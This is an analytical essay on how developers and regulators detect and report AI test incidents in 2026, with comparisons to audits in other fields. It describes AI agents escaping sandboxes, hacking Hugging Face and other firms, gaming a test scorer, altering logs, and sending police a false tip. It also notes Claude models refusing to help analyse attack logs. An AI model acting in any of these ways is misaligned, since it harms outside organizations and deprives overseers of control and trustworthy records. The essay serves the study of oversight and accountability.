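OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped its cybersecurity evaluations and began a review on 23 July. It found three break-ins the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular, an outside firm involved in the tests, and contacted the affected organizations.

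PBS reported that the earliest incidents dated from April, so at least 85 days passed before Anthropic noticed them. Once staff looked, they found them in about a day. In a document-retrieval drill in May or June, Anthropic would probably have produced the same transcripts very quickly, even though no one had yet read the evidence of a break-in they contained.

Anthropic's staff did not end these incidents either, at least in the two cases Fortune (2026) described on 31 July. In one, a harmful software package Claude had published stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. In the other, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. The harm could have been greater if it had concluded otherwise.

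The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity. Fortune reported that none of the three had, but Anthropic was still trying to contact the third. Either way, Anthropic could not rely on victims to raise the alarm the way Hugging Face had.

Anthropic's first search also missed a case. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company had used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access during a cybersecurity test. After the fourth break-in came to light, it widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other break-ins.

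The first search found three of the four known cases. Suppose the wider search also had a 75 percent chance of finding each case, independently of the others. If one case remained, the search would miss it 25 percent of the time. If five remained, it would miss all five only about once in a thousand times (0.25⁵). The result is therefore good evidence against a large number of similar break-ins, but weaker evidence that there are none. If the search tends to miss some kind of incident, the chances of finding each case are not independent, and it could miss every incident of that kind.

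### A false tip that nobody noticed for 72 days

The Philadelphia incident was different. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its commercial models, invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model claimed to remember seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the tip's wording and the police reaction.

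Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which draws on a local television report. The police system had marked the tip as spam and nobody passed it to investigators, so only luck kept it from wasting detectives' time. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

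Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. An inspector could have retrieved these instructions, confirmed that staff used them in every run and found no breach of procedure. This is a small case of means–ends decoupling, because the instructions did not cover the harm that occurred.

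The false tip had been in Anthropic's logs for more than seven weeks when the company announced its search of 481 million transcripts. Anthropic was searching for unauthorized access to computer systems, and a lie typed into a public form does not look like a break-in. A company that wants to discover unfamiliar kinds of harm also needs people to read a random sample of ordinary transcripts without deciding in advance what to look for.

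### What the logs could prove afterwards

OpenAI's records were detailed enough for a chronology timed to the minute, and Hugging Face's records supported part of it. By the time OpenAI asked about the credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. Neither company could edit the other's logs, so the matching records were much stronger evidence together than either set alone, as with the mail gateway in Zhao and colleagues' example.

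METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety organization Redwood Research also studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained false outputs that agents had planted while working out how to hide their cheating from the test's automatic scorer. All of these false outputs were experiments that a reader could easily spot.

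Agents also altered some activity logs they could reach. The investigators did not see any agent successfully change the source records behind the transcripts. If agents had been able to change them, the transcripts might have been useless as evidence. The rule that the audited party must not control the log applies here to the AI system as well as the company.

Having the logs did not guarantee that people could analyse them. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 actions by the agents. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face first asked two Claude models to help analyse the records, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model from Z.ai, which had no such restriction. A timed drill that ended when someone produced the logs would not have exposed this problem, but an exercise that required staff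 to explain a realistic attack, using the tools they would have in a real incident, probably would have.

The independent investigation by METR and Redwood was limited in scope. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to their opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They looked mainly at 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards and of its own investigation, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. They therefore confirmed much of what the agents did, but not how the staff responded.

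The public depends on OpenAI's own account of the missed alerts. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, but as OpenAI's adviser. The admissions are still fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent an alert that its staff failed to act on. It has more reason to omit one, and a detailed chronology does not rule out omissions.

These incidents tested separate abilities that a single readiness score would combine. Both companies could reconstruct events in detail. OpenAI detected suspicious activity several times but misjudged it, while Anthropic did not detect its incidents until it searched for them. Neither company prevented the harm to outsiders.

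### Reporting deadlines

Three sets of rules give developers deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities.

| Rules | Start date | Deadline | Reportable incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control of a model or from unauthorized access to its weights; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk |
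| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Largely the same as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Act's reporting duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine on 2 August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Those listed under the deadlines; "other serious harm" covers health, property, the environment and breaches of fundamental rights |

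None of the 2026 incidents clearly met California's definition. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Nobody has reported a death or injury from these incidents, so the loss of control at OpenAI does not count by itself.

The clause on deception comes closest to applying. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, and some falsified parts of their transcripts. The law excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. However, Greenblatt reports that the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed to be aiming to deceive people. A lawyer could also dispute whether the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's four break-ins fit the clause less well, because they began when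 a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet, and the false tip does not fit it at all.

The EU Code is a better match, since its five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. If it applied, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July, five days after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic's was due by 29 July. But the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists kinds of harm, such as serious damage to property, and does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The companies could therefore argue that they owed a report only under the voluntary Code. The false tip probably falls outside both definitions, because nobody suffered serious harm. The RAISE Act did not yet apply to any of the events.

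It is also unclear when OpenAI's five days to report began. By 5 July its staff knew that agents had seized control of an internal service. If this was already a serious cybersecurity breach, the report was due on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. Whoever wrote it would have had to ask what the agents had been doing since May, and might have discovered the message board in time to prevent the attack, though officials could hardly have prevented it with one day's notice.

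OpenAI's technical report does not mention telling any authority. The European Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). It is unknown who made first contact or whether either company filed a formal report.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot." The company reports that it has restricted internet access from its research systems, isolated its sandboxes more strictly and locked away the model that led the attack. It has also extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

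In the most relevant change, OpenAI wants staff to be alerted within 30 minutes of suspicious activity being detected, and to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff could let a test continue unless they saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also adding rules for misbehaving models, including who may pause a test, to the incident response plan it described in May.

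Under the new targets, a pause on 19 July would have come within an hour of the alert, by about 13:03. This might have prevented the agents from first taking credentials for OpenAI's internal systems at 14:43 and gaining control of an underlying server at 15:59. However, OpenAI announced these targets for its chain-of-thought monitors, and that day's alert came from a different security tool.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this attack, so catching the same attack again is an easy test. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff acted on it. Unannounced exercises with unfamiliar scenarios would provide better evidence, and OpenAI could publish how often staff paused the activity within an hour of the alert.

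*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the first three break-ins to a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment. After discovering the false tip and other unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a strong measure because it does not depend on anyone noticing an alert. However, it is temporary, and Anthropic set the condition for ending it and will judge whether it has been met.

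In September Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate the four break-ins independently, initially for eight weeks. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. These terms are broader than those of the six-day visit to OpenAI, and they let METR look for any incidents that Anthropic's own searches missed.

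### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state accuses the company of violating the Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every proven violation. The $2,500 figure is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but the total would depend on how the court counted violations.

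The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public had heard of about a third at most. The two figures may count incidents differently, and a company does not have to announce every minor escape. But an outsider who judged OpenAI's control of its agents by its public disclosures would have relied on a very incomplete sample that OpenAI had chosen.

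*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable." OpenAI's own chronology gives this claim some support, because its staff knew on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, and the tests restarted two days later. OpenAI can point out that it had closed the route the agents used, that the next route they used relied on a flaw nobody knew about, and that agents had never attacked another company on this scale. But the state does not have to show that OpenAI could have predicted the exact flaw if it can show that another escape was likely.

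OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes its spokesperson on the "extensive and transparent effort" it has made since July. Anthropic's disclosures support the first point, but they do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards. The case is in San Francisco Superior Court, and the state has yet to prove its allegations.

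### The Commission's questions and the research exemption

The European Commission has asked both companies for information, the situation that document-retrieval drills are meant to rehearse. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed the requests in October. They cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report, the AI Office sent the requests because it considered the documents the companies had already volunteered insufficient. The companies could evidently produce documents, but those documents lacked information the Office wanted.

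*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. The Commission could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these tests, and that some argue its research exemption protects them. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service." On a plain reading, this exemption applies to OpenAI's test, because the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype whose capabilities OpenAI was testing.

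The exemption fits some of the other models less well. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity at Hugging Face, is a commercial model, although the tested version ran with fewer safeguards. Anthropic was already selling Claude Haiku 4.5 when the model sent the false tip. The Commission could argue that a company cannot bring a model back under the exemption by testing it again.

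The Act also states that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Agents that escape from a sandbox onto the live internet are not in such a trial. The definition fits the Philadelphia case better, because Anthropic deliberately had the model carry out tasks on real websites.

There is a good reason for the exemption, because developers need to test dangerous abilities with safeguards switched off, and heavy rules could discourage such tests. But it assumes that a model still in the laboratory cannot do much harm to outsiders, and a model that was never for sale broke into Hugging Face. If the companies' reading prevails, the Act would not require developers to report serious incidents that occur while they test unreleased models, which is when they often run them with the fewest safeguards.

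## Reviews of procedure and reviews of substance at Anthropic

If the AI Act does not require developers to report what happens in tests of unreleased models, outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish and on whoever checks it. Anthropic's safety framework provides for two kinds of outside review, one of whether the company followed its own procedures and one of whether its published risk assessment is sound.

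### The yearly review of procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to commissioning a third-party review about once a year. The review assesses whether Anthropic kept the policy's main procedural commitments, and covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes."

Most of these commitments are easy to check. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and the report must describe the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The company must show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and disclose every redaction in the public version. It must also update its board each quarter on staff reports of possible policy breaches. A reviewer could verify each of these from the dates and distribution lists. The reviewer would also notice that the change log does not mention that Anthropic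 dropped its promise of emergency exercises.

It is unclear whether anyone has completed such a review. The 26 May 2026 version of Anthropic's policy updates page mentions no reviewer or result, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to announce a review, so one may have taken place unannounced.

### Late tests and weak tests

The most detailed public evidence on whether Anthropic follows its own procedures comes from the company itself. In October 2024, after a year under the first version of its policy, it disclosed four shortfalls:

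- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing a model's autonomy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring it to update the policy as well.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques.
- In one area, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the safety margin in the policy, which was meant to allow for a sixfold scale-up of the model.

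Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and Anthropic named two techniques that some tests lacked. In chain-of-thought prompting, testers have the model reason in writing before it answers. In best-of-N, they let it try N times and keep the best attempt. Suppose a model gives a correct answer to a dangerous question in 5 percent of attempts. A tester who asks once per question will record a success rate of about 5 percent. A user who asks the same question 50 times, and can recognize a correct answer, will get one with probability

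1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92.

The test result would make the model look nearly harmless, while a patient user could get the answer nine times out of ten.

The three-day delay matters much less than weak testing, though a simple count of breaches would give them equal weight. The delay lengthened the interval by about 3 percent, and Anthropic says its teams used the time to improve their elicitation, so missing the deadline may have made the results more accurate. Managers go without a late result for only three days, but a weak test can mislead them until someone runs a better one, and they won't be able to tell from the file.

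Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It responded to the weak elicitation by starting to track such gaps systematically. It addressed the other three by changing the policy, which extended the interval to six months, clarified the wording on tasks and acknowledged that Anthropic's methods could not predict the safety margin with confidence.

There were good reasons for these changes. Anthropic had found that the three-month interval led teams to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones, and it makes no sense to keep promising a margin that nobody can measure. But a company can close a gap between policy and practice by changing either one. If it relaxes the policy, reviewers will find fewer breaches in the next procedural review even if the tests are no better.

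### Who may review a risk report

External reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports have a wider task. They judge whether a report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, state where they disagree with it, and identify what would reduce the risks further. They also assess the redactions, including whether any are material to their disagreements.

Reviewers must have experience testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and must understand how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organization, the people doing the work and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Nor may any of these people have a relative, partner or housemate at the company. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve its choice.

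Within a week of giving the report to the board and the trust, Anthropic sends it to the reviewers and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They see everything except what the company must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

By then the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have already approved the report and made any decisions based on it. The reviewers can embarrass the company afterwards but have no formal chance to object beforehand. Anthropic hopes to have the external review finished before the board and the trust see the report, and may require this later.

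A full review is compulsory only if the trust requests one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and contains redactions so important that outside researchers could not judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if one year brings as much AI progress as two years otherwise would, plausibly in part because of automated research.

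Under this condition, if Anthropic underestimates how much AI is speeding up its research, it will also conclude that no outsider has to check the estimate. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that its research had not yet doubled in speed. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust could have requested an external review but had not. METR, the nonprofit that later agreed to investigate Anthropic's four break-ins, reviewed the report anyway under a separate agreement with the company.

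### What METR could see

In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the report's survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the way it divided up its questions. The report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR had seen some of it through other work, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

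METR's access varied widely over the following months. For a check of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) worked mainly from information Anthropic supplied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight.

| METR's publication | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
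|---|---|---|
| 1 September: research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and a few tests by METR | Could review and edit it |
| 20 October: misalignment section of the August risk report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| 5 November: acceleration of research, and the August report's section on it | The private report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact unpublished information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

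For the November work, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. The internal data covered training methods, computing power, forecasts for a future model and benchmark scores of unreleased models.

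Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the recent unreleased internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9, a correction no outsider could have made from published documents.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the estimate is 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but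 said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the effects add up, a rate of 1.9 consists of the old rate of 1, plus 0.72 from AI and 0.18 from other causes, such as more staff. Without AI the rate would be 1.18, and 1.9 is only 1.6 times that. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at twice the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI, so a company could double its pace and still fall short. Each of these figures is uncertain enough to change the conclusion about whether the threshold has been met.

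### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August risk report met the procedural requirements that an outsider can easily check. It described models as of 15 July and appeared on 14 August, 30 days later, the longest gap the policy allows. It was 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anyone could download it in seconds, so it would have achieved a perfect result in a document-retrieval drill.

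In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

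METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

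The public version of the report was inaccurate about how sure Anthropic was, though its sentence could be defended as true because 1.97 is less than two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) also reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July. But a reader would not have guessed that the company's own figure was within 2 percent of the threshold, or that its staff thought they might be past it. This matters because crossing the threshold can make external review compulsory.

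A review of procedure would probably have missed this, since the report was on time and complete. A proof drill might have caught it, because a reviewer working backwards from the published sentence would have reached the 1.97. Any employee with access to the unredacted report might also have caught it. In July Anthropic had reduced that group from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, because some of the information was very sensitive and the company was growing.

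Anthropic had also revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the report covers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set the threshold at double the rate of progress the company would expect without significant help from AI, and required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration. The July version also compares progress with the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models, and it requires that further acceleration seem "likely."

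Both changes make the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic explained in the change log that it did not want the threshold to count as crossed while overall progress was constant or slowing, which is sensible. A procedural reviewer would find the revision properly recorded, but a reviewer of substance should also check whether the July models would have crossed the threshold under the April wording.

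### A threshold met by expectation

As it prepared to sell shares, Anthropic changed its public position in its filings for investors. In the first, on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

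The policy allows this because it applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. There is a good argument for acting on expectations, since a trend in benchmark scores becomes visible only after the research behind it is finished. The statement is also consistent with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, in which Anthropic said that the model probably had not met the threshold, because the card concerns only that model while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

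But a claim about the future is harder to check. Anthropic does not specify in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed the news. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a share offering, which may be one reason Anthropic made the filing more candid so quickly.

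It is also unclear whether the next risk report must now go to external reviewers. External review is compulsory for reports that cover a highly capable model, and Anthropic has not said that any current model is one. But the policy's plans for a company at this threshold include external review by at least one "disinterested" party. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications and will publish more about the acceleration.

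### Access, redactions and admitted faults

METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it. The policy excludes reviewers whose success depends entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies, but any group that studies the most advanced models needs their developers' cooperation. Anthropic also chooses its reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, whereas the polluting plants in the Gujarat experiment had to accept the auditor assigned to them. So far this dependence does not seem to have made METR less willing to criticize Anthropic. It criticized the February report in May, received much greater access in August and criticized Anthropic again in November. But this is one reviewer's experience with one company, and it does not show that other critics would be treated as well.

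The redactions are a more serious obstacle for readers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This can be a legitimate safety reason, because details of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same, and the threshold exists to warn of that kind of acceleration. The redactions also protect trade secrets, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

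METR could at least say that the redactions existed and describe those that mattered to its conclusions. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and he supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company. An official body that could demand the evidence could examine it without revealing it to competitors.

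Anthropic's disclosures can also count in its favour. A company that reports no shortfalls may have none, or it may not have looked. The August report revealed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests and answers, so Anthropic raised an earlier estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. Someone at the company must have checked. But during those eleven months, staff who accurately reported their understanding of the classifiers would have been wrong about the protection they gave.

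Anthropic itself reported the late tests, the weak elicitation and the classifier gap. METR found the understated acceleration because it could compare the public report with the private one.

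## Signs that separate ceremonial compliance from control of risk

Few outsiders get to compare two versions of a report, as METR did. Outsiders usually have to judge a drill or an audit by who chose the date, the examiner and the sample, whether anyone checked the records against what happened, and whether anyone tested the safeguard itself.

| Case | Date chosen by | Examiner chosen by | Sample chosen by | Records checked against events | Safeguard tested |
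|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-minute document drill | Company | Company | Mock inspectors | No | No |
| Federal tracing of 40 foods | Investigators | Investigators | Investigators | Partly: farms confirmed what buyers had said | Yes, the tracing records |
| Gujarat audits, old rules | Auditor and plant | Plant | No sampling: every plant | No | Supposedly, but many readings were false |
| Gujarat audits, new rules | Auditor and plant; back-checks unannounced | Researchers, at random | Every plant, with a random 20% of readings repeated | Yes | Yes |
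| Simulated attacks at Y-12, 2003 | Site | Site | Site, but two guards saw the attacks beforehand | Only later, in an inquiry | Yes |
| METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report | Both, by agreement | Both, by agreement | METR, within the access it had | Partly, against internal data | No |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Yes, against two companies' logs | Yes, by a real attack |

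When outsiders controlled the sample and checked the records, as in the food traces and the Gujarat back-checks, they found far more problems than the paperwork showed. Selection may explain part of this pattern, because outside checks that find nothing rarely become well known.

Testing the safeguard is not enough if the other conditions are bad, as the leak before the simulated attacks at Y-12 showed.

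### Records compared with what happened

For *Medical errors in primary care clinics*, researchers requested 1,769 patient records from 12 clinics and obtained 1,753 (99.1 percent). The clinics would have done almost perfectly in a document-retrieval drill. But 98.0 percent of the records had documentation errors, such as a missing or inadequate patient history, and 53.2 percent showed errors in how staff had managed the patient's care.

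A reviewer who only reads a medical record can notice that an examination is missing, but not that one was invented. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, sent observers with audio recorders to follow nine emergency doctors through 180 patient visits. The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time. The observers confirmed examinations of 53.2 percent of the body systems that the doctors had recorded examining, and 38.5 percent of the recorded questions about symptoms.

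The false entries behind these figures were mostly about things that mattered little to the patient. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers could not confirm three of 55 recorded examinations of that part of the body, compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. Software that fills in standard text, and payment rules that reward long notes, probably explain much of the padding. An engineer at an AI developer might likewise tick every box on a release form after running only the tests that seemed important. An examiner who finds false entries should therefore ask which safeguards they concern before judging how dangerous they are.

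Records also leave out work that people did. In one comparison cited in *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, patients' records included 31 percent of the advice that doctors gave on stopping smoking, but 83 percent of blood pressure measurements. A gap in a safety team's log may mean that nobody ran the test or that nobody wrote it down. The computing cluster's job history could show whether the test ran.

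### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the clearest example of a second check in AI, though it concerns employers that use hiring software more than the developers that make it. It applies when an employer relies only on a tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule a human judgement. The employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool for racial and sex bias every year. It must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

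The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

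For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The study counted 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to candidates, including documents that employers supplied afterwards.

The rest may not have been breaking the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software falls under the law, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or has no software that it covers. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

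The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a motive to withhold a low ratio, because it could help someone sue them for discrimination.

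Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers do sometimes publish unfavourable results. But some audits used randomly generated scores for fictitious applicants. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so such an audit will tend to find no bias, whatever the real tool does.

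Missing data was a more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios they could test might really be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group in question. If the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share would be 28 percent. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked this information for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

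In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the first two years of the law's enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had a written procedure for such reviews, the "Enforcement Workbook", but did not use it, so policy–practice decoupling occurred at the regulator itself.

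The 17 findings are potential violations, and nobody has established how many are real. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department declined to investigate all of them fully. Their firm sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. They write that the department saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources, but agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Both reviews covered only companies already known to have published an audit, so neither could find an employer that had illegally published nothing.

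*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that the department relied mainly on complaints to find violations and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 line, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. These calls tested the complaint system more directly than any review of its paperwork could. Because so many calls failed to get through, the small number of complaints was weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

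Enforcement may become stricter now that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

### Seven signs and their innocent explanations

The cases suggest seven signs that a company's compliance may be ceremonial. None is proof, because a well-run company can show any of them.

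| Sign | Supporting case | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that never fail | One auditor of hiring tools had no published failures | The tools are good, or their makers fix faults before the audit | Unpublished results, and whether the test catches a fault that someone has planted |
| Activity that rises before inspections | US nursing homes added nurses' hours and then cut them | Staff are learning, or the inspectors create extra work | Automatic records from ordinary days, including some months later |
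| Results clustered just inside a limit | 73% of Gujarat auditors' particulate readings were just below it | People stop improving once they meet a limit | Repeat measurements by someone independent |
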